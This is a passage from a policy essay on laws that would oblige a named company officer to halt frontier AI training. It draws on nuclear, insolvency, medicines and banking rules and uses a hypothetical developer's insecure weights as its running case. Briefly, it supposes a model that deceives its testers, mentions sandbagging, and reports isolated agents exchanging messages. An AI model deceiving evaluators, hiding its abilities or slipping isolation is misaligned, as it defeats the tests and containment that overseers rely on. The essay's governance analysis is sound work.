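Germany's response to the pandemic suggests that a government may suspend such a duty when many companies face it at once. In 2020 the justice ministry announced that it would suspend the duty to file for insolvency for affected companies until 30 September, under certain conditions, according to SKW Schwarz's *Obligation to file for insolvency is suspended*. Schultze & Braun's *Insolvency and Restructuring in Germany* (2021) notes that the suspension was one of the first measures German legislators took. They had a fair reason, since many otherwise sound companies had lost their income through no fault of their own. But if a newly discovered flaw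 obliged every large AI developer to halt in the same week, the government would probably face similar pressure to suspend the duty to halt.

### Medicines

The medicines rule is the closest to a duty on one named officer. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, a manufacturer of medicines in the EU must always have at least one Qualified Person available, a specialist with a prescribed education and practical experience. Before a batch goes on sale, the Qualified Person must confirm that the company made and tested it as the law and the medicine's marketing authorisation require. The authorisation sets out what the medicine contains and how the company must make and test it. The company may release the batch once the Qualified Person has certified it in a register.

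Suppose a laboratory finds that the tablets in one batch dissolve more slowly than the authorisation allows. The Qualified Person cannot certify the batch, so it stays in the warehouse. If instead a machine had stopped for ten minutes but the finished tablets passed every test, the Qualified Person could still certify the batch. EU manufacturing guidance allows certification after an unplanned deviation if the medicine meets its approved specifications and the company has assessed the effects.

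A batch cannot be sold if the Qualified Person keeps quiet, whereas a council's spending continues if its finance officer does. Managers who want the batch released must therefore persuade the Qualified Person to sign a false statement, which is much riskier for that person than saying nothing. A similar rule would forbid Northmoor to train beyond a set point until its head of safety had certified that the weights were secure. Because she could not certify this, the run would stop there without anyone having to issue a notice.

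Certification would delay even developers whose security was good, and an officer who signs every few weeks may start to treat the signature as a formality. It is hard to judge how common that is among Qualified Persons, because manufacturers do not generally publish how many batches they refuse. Regulators recall some certified medicines, so the check does not catch every defect. The rule also controls only release, so a factory may go on making tablets while a batch waits, whereas Northmoor's problem arises during training, before there is anything to release.

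### What these duties have that AI law lacks

All three duties depend on conditions that current AI law provides only in part.

| | Reactor operator | German directors | Qualified Person | Northmoor today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable condition | Yes, such as gallons a minute | Clear for unpaid debts, less so for forecasts | Yes, test results against an approved specification | Only for some promises |
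| Licence | Yes | None for most companies | Yes, to manufacture and to sell | No |
| Known safe state | Cold shutdown | Not needed, as work can continue | The batch stays in the warehouse | Depends on the danger |
| Court that takes over | No | Yes | No | No |

None of the three has everything in the table, so an AI law could probably work without some of it too. A measurable condition seems the hardest to do without, and Northmoor has one, because engineers can test whether a contractor's account can copy the weights. Measuring whether a model would give a terrorist substantial help would be much harder.

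No American developer needs a licence to train a model. Perez notes that the executive order on frontier AI signed in June 2026 expressly does not authorise mandatory preclearance. Under licensing, the regulator would control the limits that Northmoor now sets for itself.

The EU AI Act requires that a high-risk system can halt "in a safe state", but Perez observes that the Act does not define one. Engineers can save a training run, stop the computers and resume later, but the saved weights are still on Northmoor's machines, where the contractor's account can copy them. So stopping protects the public only if it happens before the model reaches the dangerous level. Stopping a deployed agent can be harder, since it may leave a task half finished.

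No court is prepared to take over Northmoor. An administrator who knows how to run an insolvent machine manufacturer would probably not know how to secure a frontier model, and many of the people who do know work for Northmoor or its competitors.

### The objection that rivals carry on

Northmoor would stop for ten weeks while its rivals went on training, and it might lose customers, staff and its technical lead. This loss is not in itself a convincing objection, because lawmakers have decided that safety is worth similar losses in other industries. A reactor that shuts down earns nothing while other power stations sell electricity in its place, and a pharmaceutical company that holds back a batch may lose sales to a competitor.

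A more serious worry is that the halt might not make the public safer. Shutting down a leaking reactor stops the leak, but when Northmoor stops work on a model with dangerous hacking skills, a rival may release an equally skilled model a few weeks later. If the rival is less careful, the halt could make matters worse by giving it the lead.

Anthropic made part of this argument when it contested the government's directive in June 2026. It said that other public models had comparable capabilities, that the reported method of bypassing its safeguards was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. If it was right about the other models, the directive inconvenienced Anthropic's users without denying attackers much. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in making that claim. It had fully restored access by 1 July, after training a filter to block the reported method. An interruption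 of less than three weeks is weak evidence about whether a longer one would let competitors gain a lasting advantage.

Competition is a much weaker argument against a halt for poor security than against a halt over what a model could help criminals do. Northmoor has to stop because somebody might steal its weights. A rival that carries on does not make that theft more likely, and every badly guarded model gives thieves another opportunity, so Northmoor's halt reduces the risk even if nobody else stops. If its weights were secure and the concern was that any model this capable would help criminals once it was on sale, a rival's model would help them just as much. Northmoor's halt would then gain only some time, though that time could still be useful, for instance to repair software before attackers had the new tool.

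Lawmakers could respond by putting the same duty on every frontier developer, as American law does with reactor operators. Northmoor's rivals would then have to stop when their own security failed. Companies with good security would rarely have to stop, which would give them a competitive advantage. But the shared duty would not make every company stop at the same time, and Northmoor would still lose ten weeks when it had to stop.

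The same duty can also affect developers unequally. If each developer had to keep only its own promises, the one with the vaguest safety framework would be the least constrained, so the law would need a minimum standard for all of them. A developer that searches hard for problems will also find more reasons to stop. Davis-Besse kept running for years partly because its operator did not find, or did not admit, what was wrong. Regular tests by outsiders would reduce the benefit of not looking, but they would not cover developers below the law's computing threshold or in countries without the law.

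Another reply is that halts can be short. The reactor in the example went from the discovery of the leak to hot shutdown in 16 hours, and many leaks take less time to fix. Northmoor's loss depends on its lead. If it is four months ahead of its nearest rival and both companies progress at the same speed, a ten-week halt reduces its lead to about seven weeks. If it is only one month ahead, it ends up about six weeks behind. A law could limit every halt to three weeks, but Northmoor would then resume with seven weeks of repairs still to do. Lawmakers might do better to narrow the halt by allowing work that does not bring the model closer to the dangerous level.

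An international agreement would answer the objection most fully because it could bind foreign rivals, and some competitors say they want one. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies called for an international capacity to pace automated AI development. In September Amodei proposed coordinated checkpoints for capabilities and evaluators placed inside the companies. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his proposal the same day. Their support makes it harder to claim that competition rules out any common restraint.

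These endorsements are not binding, though, and an agreement on the general pace of development would not settle when one company must stop because of its own failure. Perez makes a similar point about the September proposals, which leave open the legal conditions for stopping a system already in operation. Governments would also have to verify halts in other countries, where a data centre that has stopped one training run may look much the same from outside as one that has not. Negotiating all this could easily take longer than developing several generations of models.

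Common rules can spread without a treaty. The nuclear plants at Krško and Cofrentes both work within American-style operating limits, probably because both have American-designed reactors. AI developers design their own models, so no supplier can pass limits on to them in the same way. Large customers or insurers might insist on common limits, but they have no power over a developer that keeps its model for internal use.

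### Moving the work abroad

A reactor operator cannot move its reactor to another country, but Northmoor could move a training run abroad, perhaps within days, if it already rented suitable computers there. Its engineers would copy the half-trained model to a foreign data centre and continue training it. A halt that applied only to computers inside the country would therefore achieve little, and the copying might expose the weights to more people.

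The law could instead bind the company and its responsible officer wherever the computing takes place. It could also deal with sudden moves, as European insolvency law does. EU courts normally presume that a company has its main centre at its registered office, but they drop the presumption if the company moved that office to another member state in the three months before someone requested insolvency proceedings. A halt law could similarly keep the duty in force for any run that began under it, even if the company then moved the run. This would cover Northmoor if it moved the run after the evaluator's discovery, but not a company that had set up a foreign subsidiary years earlier and trained all its models there.

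Governments could also restrict the export of the weights themselves. The June 2026 directive covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, so the American government is evidently prepared to treat access to a model as an export. But Perez reports that the government neither published the directive nor stated its legal basis, which makes it a poor foundation for a permanent rule. Export controls would also not cover models that foreign companies train in their own countries.

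The medicines rule is a more durable answer because it applies where the product is sold. A Qualified Person must also certify imported batches, which generally must be retested inside the EU unless the EU has a suitable agreement with the exporting country. A manufacturer that still wants European customers therefore gains little by moving its factory. An AI law could likewise require certification before anyone deploys a model in the country, wherever the developer trained it. Giving up the American or European market would be expensive for most large developers. However, a check at deployment would not cover training or internal use abroad.

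## Who would hold the duty and what would protect them

In a medicines factory, one Qualified Person signs the certificate, is responsible for its accuracy and holds back the batch if something is wrong. AI companies and lawmakers usually split these tasks between several people, and an impressive title can make a post seem to have more authority than it does.

### Four roles that people often merge

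Northmoor could give its head of safety any of these roles:

- A certifier signs a statement that the company has met its obligations. If she signed in January, the contractor's account gives her nothing to do until next January, unless the law forbids work without a current certificate.
- An accountable person carries out the safety framework and takes the blame if it fails. She would organise the ten weeks of repairs but might have no say over the training run.
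- A person with power to halt may stop the run. She may also decide not to.
- A person obliged to halt must stop the run once the trigger has arisen.

An officer-triggered halt requires an officer with both the duty and the power to halt work. The same person can also sign certificates and be accountable for a framework, but neither of those roles gives her the power to stop work.

### What bills and voluntary texts provide

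The June 2024 draft of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), required an annual certification of compliance, signed under penalty of perjury by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. Legislators removed the perjury penalty that August but kept the signed statement. The bill they passed also required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, according to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog. However, it did not specify who had to order a shutdown.

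Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, a 2025 policy proposal, would similarly have each company name a "primarily responsible corporate officer" for its safety framework, while the company itself certified compliance. Before deploying a model, the company would also have to confirm that it had put the framework into practice. If it could not truthfully do so, it would have to hold the model back, but it could continue training the model, as Northmoor wants to do.

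The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would have an outside auditor assess a large developer's internal controls each year, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for the framework. The developer would have to publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days. An auditor could therefore embarrass Northmoor for giving its head of safety a title but no authority, though the audit provision does not specify how much authority is enough.

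Under the White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026, an internal team at each company checks whether the company's safety controls work, and an independent board committee receives reports from the team and an outside auditor (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). The committee must make sure the company fixes any problems. That makes its members accountable, but Business Standard mentions no duty to stop work until the problems are fixed, and the accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

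### Posts that companies have created themselves

Two companies have gone further than these texts and given someone the power to halt work. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, has a Responsible Scaling Officer approve development and deployment decisions based on the company's risk assessments. The officer and the chief executive together make the final decision on whether an assessment is adequate and what the company may do next. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that elects some of Anthropic's directors. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Trust must also approve it.

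Formally, the officer can stop a model by refusing approval. But the policy's governance section has no rule for disagreements between the officer and the chief executive and does not limit who may remove the officer. Anthropic (2026) lists the main changes in the next three versions, up to May, and none concerns the officer's powers. One change clarifies that Anthropic may pause development whenever it thinks fit, but does not require it to do so.

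In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He understands the models and has the standing to contradict a chief executive, but he also has a founder's stake in the company and helps lead the research he must judge.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group evaluates risks and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, while the Safety and Security Committee, made up of board members, can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, as OpenAI (2025) told governments before the Paris AI summit. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, would not tell Fortune (2025) whether it had ever held up a release. He later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical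 of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes this testimony and reports that Kolter said the company had not resisted.

Kolter's testimony is the best available evidence that a safety body inside an AI company can delay a product. The evidence is thin because OpenAI has not disclosed when the delays happened, how long they lasted or what they cost. If they cost little, the committee has not yet faced Northmoor's problem.

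### Choosing between the candidates

The officer has to find out about the problem, be willing to act on it and be able to stop the work. No existing post meets all three requirements well.

| | Knowledge | Independence | Authority today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Broad, but filtered by staff | Low, since a halt damages the business he runs | Full |
| Head of safety | Good on what models can do | Limited, since the chief executive can usually dismiss her | Usually advisory |
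| Head of security | Good on threats to the weights, less so on what models can do | Limited, for the same reason | Can close accounts |
| Board committee | Depends on reports | Potentially high | Can overrule managers, but must meet first |

The argument for giving the duty to the chief executive is that no manager can overrule him or dismiss him overnight. However, he can already pause the run, so the duty would add only a sanction for failing to do so. Nobody else at Northmoor would have a legal reason to contradict him, either.

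A board committee is more independent in principle, but it learns of problems late. OpenAI staff noticed in May 2026 that agents that should have been isolated were exchanging messages. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, responders linked suspicious activity to an evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings, and it found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members had their own staff. Sharing a duty among several members also makes it easier for each of them to wait for the others.

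A committee can also be less independent than it looks. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records that OpenAI's nonprofit parent was to keep control when the company became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, but every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says the nonprofit must have a second director who is not on the company's board within a year. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI had not named one by September 2026.

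The head of security would probably hear about the contractor's account first and could close it. But she might not know that the model was about to reach the dangerous level, and the duty also has to cover obligations unrelated to theft.

That leaves the head of safety, who seems the best choice even though she has the least authority today. A statute can easily give her authority, and can protect her from the chief executive, but it cannot easily ensure that a part-time director notices what is happening in a training run. The board committee would be more useful if it appointed her and decided whether she may be dismissed.

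### How British banks assign responsibility to one person

Britain's Senior Managers Regime has applied to banks since March 2016 and now covers most of the financial industry. Britain introduced it because it had been hard to hold anyone responsible for the 2008 financial crisis. A parliamentary commission reported in 2013 that senior bankers either claimed not to have known of a problem or used what it called the "Murder on the Orient Express" defence, saying that everyone had shared in the decision.

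It works in four steps:

1. The regulators list the senior posts that the regime covers, such as chief executive, chief risk officer and head of compliance.
2. The bank gives each holder a written statement of responsibilities. It also keeps a map of who is responsible for what, so that gaps show.
3. A regulator must approve each person before she starts.
4. If the bank breaks a rule in her area, the regulator can act against her personally if it proves that she did not take the steps one could reasonably expect of someone in her position.

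Parliament first passed a harsher version that would have required the manager to prove she had taken reasonable steps, but repealed that rule before it took effect.

The evidence on the regime's effects is favourable but weak. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators, about 95% of the firms surveyed reported a positive effect on behaviour. But firms have a reason to tell a regulator that its rules work, and other banking reforms took effect in the same years. The regulators have also completed few cases against individuals. In one, in 2023, the Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer over a botched move to a new computer system that locked customers out of their accounts. He had not ensured that the bank got enough assurance that its supplier was ready. An AI safety officer who accepted a security contractor's word without checking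 would be in a similar position.

The regime makes managers accountable but does not oblige any of them to stop the bank's business. Its value for an AI law lies in its written statements of responsibility and the regulator's approval of appointments. If the statement for Northmoor's head of safety included the duty to halt, neither she nor the chief executive could later claim that the decision belonged to someone else. The regulator's approval would also make it harder for him to choose a pliable officer, which matters a great deal because he would rarely need to dismiss such an officer.

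### What she needs to do the job

Councils and medicines manufacturers can draw on established professions, whose members have qualifications to lose and colleagues who will support them. AI safety has no equivalent profession. A law could require relevant experience and let a regulator judge each candidate, as in banking, but a professional body with its own standards would probably take years to develop.

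The officer also needs staff whom the chief executive cannot quietly reassign. The *Financial Times* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Outsiders could not easily tell which account was right. A council must give its finance officer the staff she considers sufficient. An AI law could copy that rule and also require the company to publish its safety officer's budget.

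The responsible officer should be able to look at test results herself, because a summary from the team that wants to continue may leave out the worst of them. She should have at least the access that OpenAI offers to outsiders. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four organisations that will assess its models from inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes OpenAI's list of what they may receive, including saved versions of models in training, source code, evaluation data and monitoring systems. OpenAI decides what each assessment needs, and Zvi argues that this falls short of the employee-level access its chief executive had promised. The officer should have access without having to request it. Outside evaluators should also send her their findings when they send them to the chief executive.

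Much of what the officer learns will come from engineers, so they need protection too. Under its policy, Anthropic promises to protect staff who report possible breaches, lets them report anonymously, and sends complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to a board member. A case from British banking shows why anonymity matters. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter about a colleague he had recruited, but he kept his job.

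The officer needs a deputy with the same access, since the duty to halt work may arise while she is ill or on a plane. If most of her pay is in Northmoor shares, issuing a notice could cost her more than any salary she might lose, so the law should limit how much of her pay depends on the share price or on product launches.

### Limits on dismissal

California already gives the officer some protection. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents for disclosing catastrophic risks or breaches of the Act. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that such an employee can sue and ask for a preliminary injunction. If the employee shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company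 must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

The statute protects disclosures to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, an employee's superiors, and colleagues who can investigate the problem, but it does not list the public. A head of safety who published a notice on the company's website might therefore be unprotected, so a halt law would have to cover the notice expressly.

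Other laws make dismissal itself harder. Under EU data protection law, a company may not dismiss its data protection officer for performing her tasks, but it can give another reason. The German company Leistritz did so in 2018, when it told its officer that it was restructuring and would outsource the work. German law goes further and requires a cause serious enough for instant dismissal, and in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that member states may have such stricter rules. Under EU banking law, executives may not remove the head of risk without prior approval from the board in its supervisory role.

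An English council can dismiss its finance officer for misconduct only by a vote of the full council. Before voting, it must consider advice from a panel with independent members, appointed at least 20 working days earlier. A similar rule at Northmoor would keep the officer in post beyond the two weeks it has before its model becomes dangerous. The rule does not cover redundancy, however, so an employer could use a reorganisation as a pretext for removing the officer.

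Strong protection can keep a bad officer in her job, so Northmoor's board committee should be able to remove her for dishonesty, incompetence or repeated poor judgement, but not for the opinion in a notice she is about to publish.

### Dismissed the night before

Suppose that at 6 p.m. on Tuesday, Northmoor's head of safety tells the chief executive that she will publish her notice at 9 the next morning. He thinks she is wrong, because his staff are watching the contractor's account and he expects the model to take longer than two weeks to reach the dangerous level. At 11 p.m. he dismisses her, and the company closes her accounts.

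Under California law today, a dismissed officer could go to the attorney general and ask a court to reinstate her. The court might take days or weeks, and the run would continue while it decided. Even if she won, she would return to a post with no power to halt the work.

If a new law gave Northmoor's senior officer the duty to halt work but only a right to sue over dismissal, her post would be empty at 9 a.m. and the duty would pass to her deputy, who would have just seen her boss dismissed. This might go as it did in October 1973, when President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general refused and resigned, and his deputy also refused and left. The next in line, Robert Bork, dismissed Cox that evening. A federal judge ruled the dismissal illegal in November, but Cox did not return. Northmoor's deputy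 would have a stronger reason to refuse than Bork had, because staying silent would be illegal, but a determined chief executive might still need only one person to give in.

Under a better rule, the dismissal would not take effect until the board committee had approved it, so she would still be the responsible officer at 9 a.m. But with her accounts closed, she could not publish her notice on the company's website, so the law should let her publish it through a government register. The register could also list each developer's current officer, as Britain's financial regulator does for senior managers, so that engineers and suppliers could check whether her notice was valid.

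The law could also let the officer lodge the notice before she speaks to the chief executive. She would sign it on Tuesday afternoon, and the register would publish it automatically at 9 a.m. on Wednesday unless she withdrew it and gave written reasons. She could still consult him in case he knew, for example, that someone had closed the contractor's account an hour earlier. Dismissing her would no longer stop the notice. He could still press her to withdraw it, but he would have only that night to do so, and she would have to sign false reasons if she gave in.

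None of these protections help if the employer suspects the officer is about to call a halt and dismisses her before she has lodged anything. The law could therefore forbid frontier training while the post is vacant, much as a medicines manufacturer must always have a Qualified Person available. Dismissing her would then require the employer to stop any training run immediately, which is what the dismissal was meant to prevent.

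The vacancy rule would need an exception for ordinary absences. British banks may cover a senior manager's temporary or unforeseen absence for up to 12 weeks without the regulator's approval. Northmoor's deputy could fill in on the same terms after an illness or a resignation, but not after a dismissal. The chief executive might then offer the officer a large sum to resign. This would be less useful if Northmoor, like British banks, had to take reasonable steps to give a new senior manager the information she needs, including about unresolved problems. The deputy would then learn of the contractor's account on her first day and have to form her own opinion of it.

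The chief executive may be right about the account, and these rules would only prevent him from settling the dispute by removing the person who disagrees with him.

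## When safety obligations count as impossible to meet

Northmoor's chief executive and its head of safety disagree about whether the company can still keep its promise about the model weights. A council's finance officer answers the equivalent question by comparing two sums of money. But a developer's safety obligations cover things as different as access controls, test results and incident reports, and the developer wrote many of those obligations itself. A halt law therefore has to define when an obligation "cannot be met" and specify which obligations count.

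### Four situations that look alike

Northmoor could be in any of these situations:

- A past breach. Somebody used the contractor's account in March to copy an older model, and Northmoor has since closed the account.
- A present failure. The new model has already reached the dangerous level, and the account can still copy it.
- A forecast failure. The model will reach the level in two weeks, and the repairs will take ten.
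- A high risk that breaks no obligation. The weights are secure, but the model has begun to deceive the staff who test it, and Northmoor's safety framework does not mention deception.

A halt cannot recover weights that someone has already copied, so a past breach calls for a report, and for a halt only if its cause remains. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explains how developers can comply with the AI Act. Its signatories have five days to report a serious security breach such as stolen weights, according to Kodama and Chen. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident under California's SB 53, and will have 72 hours under New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. But both states count stolen weights as such an incident only if the theft leads to death or injury. The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the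 U.S. House, would count the theft even without such harm.

A failure is easiest to prove once it has begun, but by then the dangerous model is already exposed. A halt does the most good before that, so the law needs to define when a predicted failure counts. A workable definition is that an obligation cannot be met if the company's earliest date for complying falls after the date the obligation begins to apply. At Northmoor, the earliest date for complying is ten weeks away, and the obligation is due to apply in two. The chief executive expects the model to take longer than two weeks to reach the point where the obligation applies, but even if it took six, the repairs would finish four weeks too late. He would have to show that the model needs more than ten weeks, or that the engineers can secure the weights sooner. A halt postpones the date the obligation applies, because the model gains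 no new skills while training is stopped.

Both dates are estimates, so the law must also set a standard of likelihood. The council rule uses "likely". A lower standard would suit a danger that is hard to reverse, but it would lead to more halts that prove unnecessary.

The case of the deceptive model is the hardest, and it may be common. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria that they adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Nine of the twelve scored zero for commitments to look for previously unknown kinds of risk, and none scored above 10%. If the officer's duty to halt work arises only when the company breaks an obligation, she would have no grounds to act in such cases. The law could allow but not require her to halt work, or it could place a general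 obligation on the company not to run unreasonable risks.

### The officer's opinion or a measured threshold

A measured trigger imposes the duty when a result passes a limit fixed in advance, such as a leak limit in a reactor's licence. The officer cannot delay by saying she is still deciding, and a court can later check whether she should have acted. An opinion trigger imposes the duty when it appears to the officer that the company will fail to meet its obligations. This covers problems that nobody foresaw when drafting the law, but it also lets an officer delay by not settling on an opinion, as in Croydon, where a report stayed in draft for nine weeks.

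Developers have published few figures that a law could adopt. Eight of the twelve developers scored 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds. Most of them used phrases such as "meaningful uplift", meaning help beyond what a person could get elsewhere, without saying how much would be meaningful. No developer set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a limit on the share of bypass attempts that succeed.

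OpenAI has one of the few numerical thresholds, which applies to models that speed up AI research. A model crosses it by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months. The figure is clear, but an officer who had to wait for it would not learn that the model had crossed the threshold until months after the speed-up began.

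A budget gap is also easier to assess because every part of it is measured in pounds. A council that overspends on social care can make up the difference by spending less on roads, but Northmoor cannot make up for insecure weights by training its model to refuse more harmful requests. The officer therefore has to assess each obligation separately, and the law has to name the obligations that require work to stop if they are not met. Exposed weights should stop work, but a transparency report published a week late should not.

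Stelling and colleagues want thresholds to include a safety margin, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and a limit set exactly at the dangerous level leaves no room for error. They also point out that a model might hide its abilities during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. A low score would then be falsely reassuring, and an officer bound only by the score could not act on her suspicions.

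The two kinds of trigger work best together. The law could set numerical thresholds for whatever engineers can measure reliably and rely on the officer's opinion for the rest. To limit her freedom to wait, it could make the duty arise when a reasonable officer with the same information would conclude that the company will fail to meet its safety obligations, whatever she says she believed. It could also require her to decide in writing within, say, three days of receiving an evaluator's findings. Neither rule exists for council finance officers.

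### Which obligations could supply the trigger

SB 53 creates safety obligations mainly by requiring developers to keep their own promises. ARI, an American advocacy group, argued in November 2025 that this falls well short of a duty to be safe. A developer that discovers a catastrophic risk in a model already on the market does not have to reduce it unless the developer committed to do so in its own framework. SB 53 also sets no minimum for what developers must promise in their frameworks. In ARI's view, a company could lawfully publish a framework stating that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. Because that framework would contain no safety commitments to meet, the company's officer would never have to halt work.

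New York's RAISE Act was stronger as first passed. According to ARI, it barred developers from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. That ban would have given an officer a reason to halt work that didn't depend on the company's promises, though it covered only deployment. The legislature dropped the ban when it replaced the original text with one much closer to California's law. A large developer must now describe "in detail" how it sets thresholds, reduces risks, secures unreleased weights and manages internal use, and must comply with what it has written. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one.

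The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to what a halt law would need. It applies to "systemic risks", which include help with weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. Signatories commit to developing, releasing or using a model only if they have judged these risks acceptable. They must act before proceeding if the risks are unacceptable or if they can foresee that they soon will be. They must also divide each risk into measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models.

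The Code has a minimum standard that covers Northmoor's case. Kodama and Chen explain that a signatory's security must at least protect against insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. A contractor whose account can copy the weights is an insider threat, and Northmoor could not remove the obligation to protect against insiders by rewriting its framework. However, each signatory judges for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Code is also voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety part, while Meta has not and must show compliance with the Act in another way.

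The FRONTIER Act would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed independent evaluator. At least every six months, the evaluator would report on whether the company reaches "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the Act defines as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The evaluator would also report within seven days of concluding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds.

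This standard guides the evaluator more than it binds the company. The bill would fine a very large developer for refusing access or failing to respond to a report, but not for falling below acceptable levels. The procedure is also slow for a case like Northmoor's. The evaluator would have seven days to report, and the company would have another 21 to send the government its response, along with the evaluator's opinion of that response. The exchange might therefore not end until day 28, two weeks after the model became dangerous. If the evaluator thought a catastrophe was imminent, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, but the government would then make the decision.

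The law could make better use of the same evaluator by having its adverse finding trigger an officer's duty to halt. Northmoor's head of safety would then have to halt the run on the day she received the finding. She would not need to form her own opinion, and the chief executive would gain little by pressuring her.

### Promises that the developer can rewrite

Where a developer's own promises trigger the duty to halt, that duty depends on what the developer has promised about halting. Stelling and colleagues scored each company's framework on whether it contained a clear policy of stopping development when the company could not achieve the controls it needed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored highest at 50%, which means important gaps remain. The other eight scored 25% or less.

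Even the best four companies left themselves ways to avoid stopping. OpenAI committed to "halt further development" of models at its highest capability level, but did not commit to withdrawing models already in use. Anthropic committed to pause training, but used weaker language about deployment. Meta would stop only if its model "uniquely" made a catastrophe possible, so it would not have to stop if a rival had an equally dangerous model. xAI wrote that it "may" shut a system down temporarily, and an officer could never show that a company had broken a promise worded that way.

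METR's results for the same twelve companies look more encouraging. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks and for halting development in eight. The two studies' figures are compatible because METR recorded whether a framework contained such conditions, while Stelling and colleagues judged how firm they were. But the studies also disagree in places. METR did not list xAI among the companies with conditions for halting development, although xAI shares the top score in the other study. If two groups of specialists can read the same document so differently, a court might struggle to decide whether a company had broken it.

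The scores measure only the companies' written frameworks, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework requires. The study's authors work for SaferAI, a non-profit that also helped G42, one of the twelve companies, write its framework.

Companies also change their frameworks. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 omitted them. A month earlier, xAI had released Grok 4, whose results in hacking tests exceeded the draft's figures. Google DeepMind's definition of a dangerous acceleration in AI research once included an example, twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The third version of its framework refers only to "historical rates". Neither company clearly justified its change, so outsiders cannot tell whether it removed the figures because it had learned they were wrong or because they were inconvenient.

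Anthropic made the most important change, in February 2026. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it had committed to pause training more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0 removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. The news site Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Stelling and colleagues credit the company with explaining its reasons at length, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind. Their 50% score for Anthropic is based on version 2.2, so it counts the commitment that version 3.0 removed.

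If a law had required Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer to halt work whenever the company could not keep its pause commitment, that duty would have lapsed in February, when the company dropped the commitment, and no one would have broken the law. The commitment may never have been enforceable anyway, because it was in Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and not in the separate Frontier Compliance Framework that the company published in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. A developer can thus keep its more demanding promises out of the document that covers its legal obligations.

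Neither New York's law nor the FRONTIER Act would prevent such changes. Both let a developer amend its framework and give it 30 days to publish a justification. Northmoor could replace "no unauthorised person can copy the weights" with "we take appropriate steps to protect the weights" tomorrow. Its model would reach the dangerous level on day 14, and the public might not learn why the promise had changed until day 30.

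A halt law could close this gap by preventing amendments that weaken a promise from applying to models already in training. Northmoor could still correct a bad threshold for its next model. If a threshold were badly wrong for the current model, a regulator could approve an exception, as happens with reactor operating limits. This rule would not help if the promise was weak from the start, a problem only a statutory minimum can fix. The FRONTIER Act would let officials set minimum requirements for frameworks. The bill lists topics these requirements must cover but does not fix how strict they must be.

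Promises that depend on competitors need separate treatment, because a lapse at one company can cancel the officer's duty at another. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection, since Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. The third version of Google DeepMind's policy also lets the company compare its risks with those of competitors when it decides whether to deploy.

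### When a halt is worth its cost

Lawmakers have to decide which failures are serious enough to stop work, and an officer with a discretionary power has to decide when to use it. A simple rule can help both. Let p be the probability of a serious loss if work continues, L the size of the loss, e the share of the expected loss that a halt would prevent, and C the cost of the halt. Then a halt is worthwhile if

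p × e × L > C.

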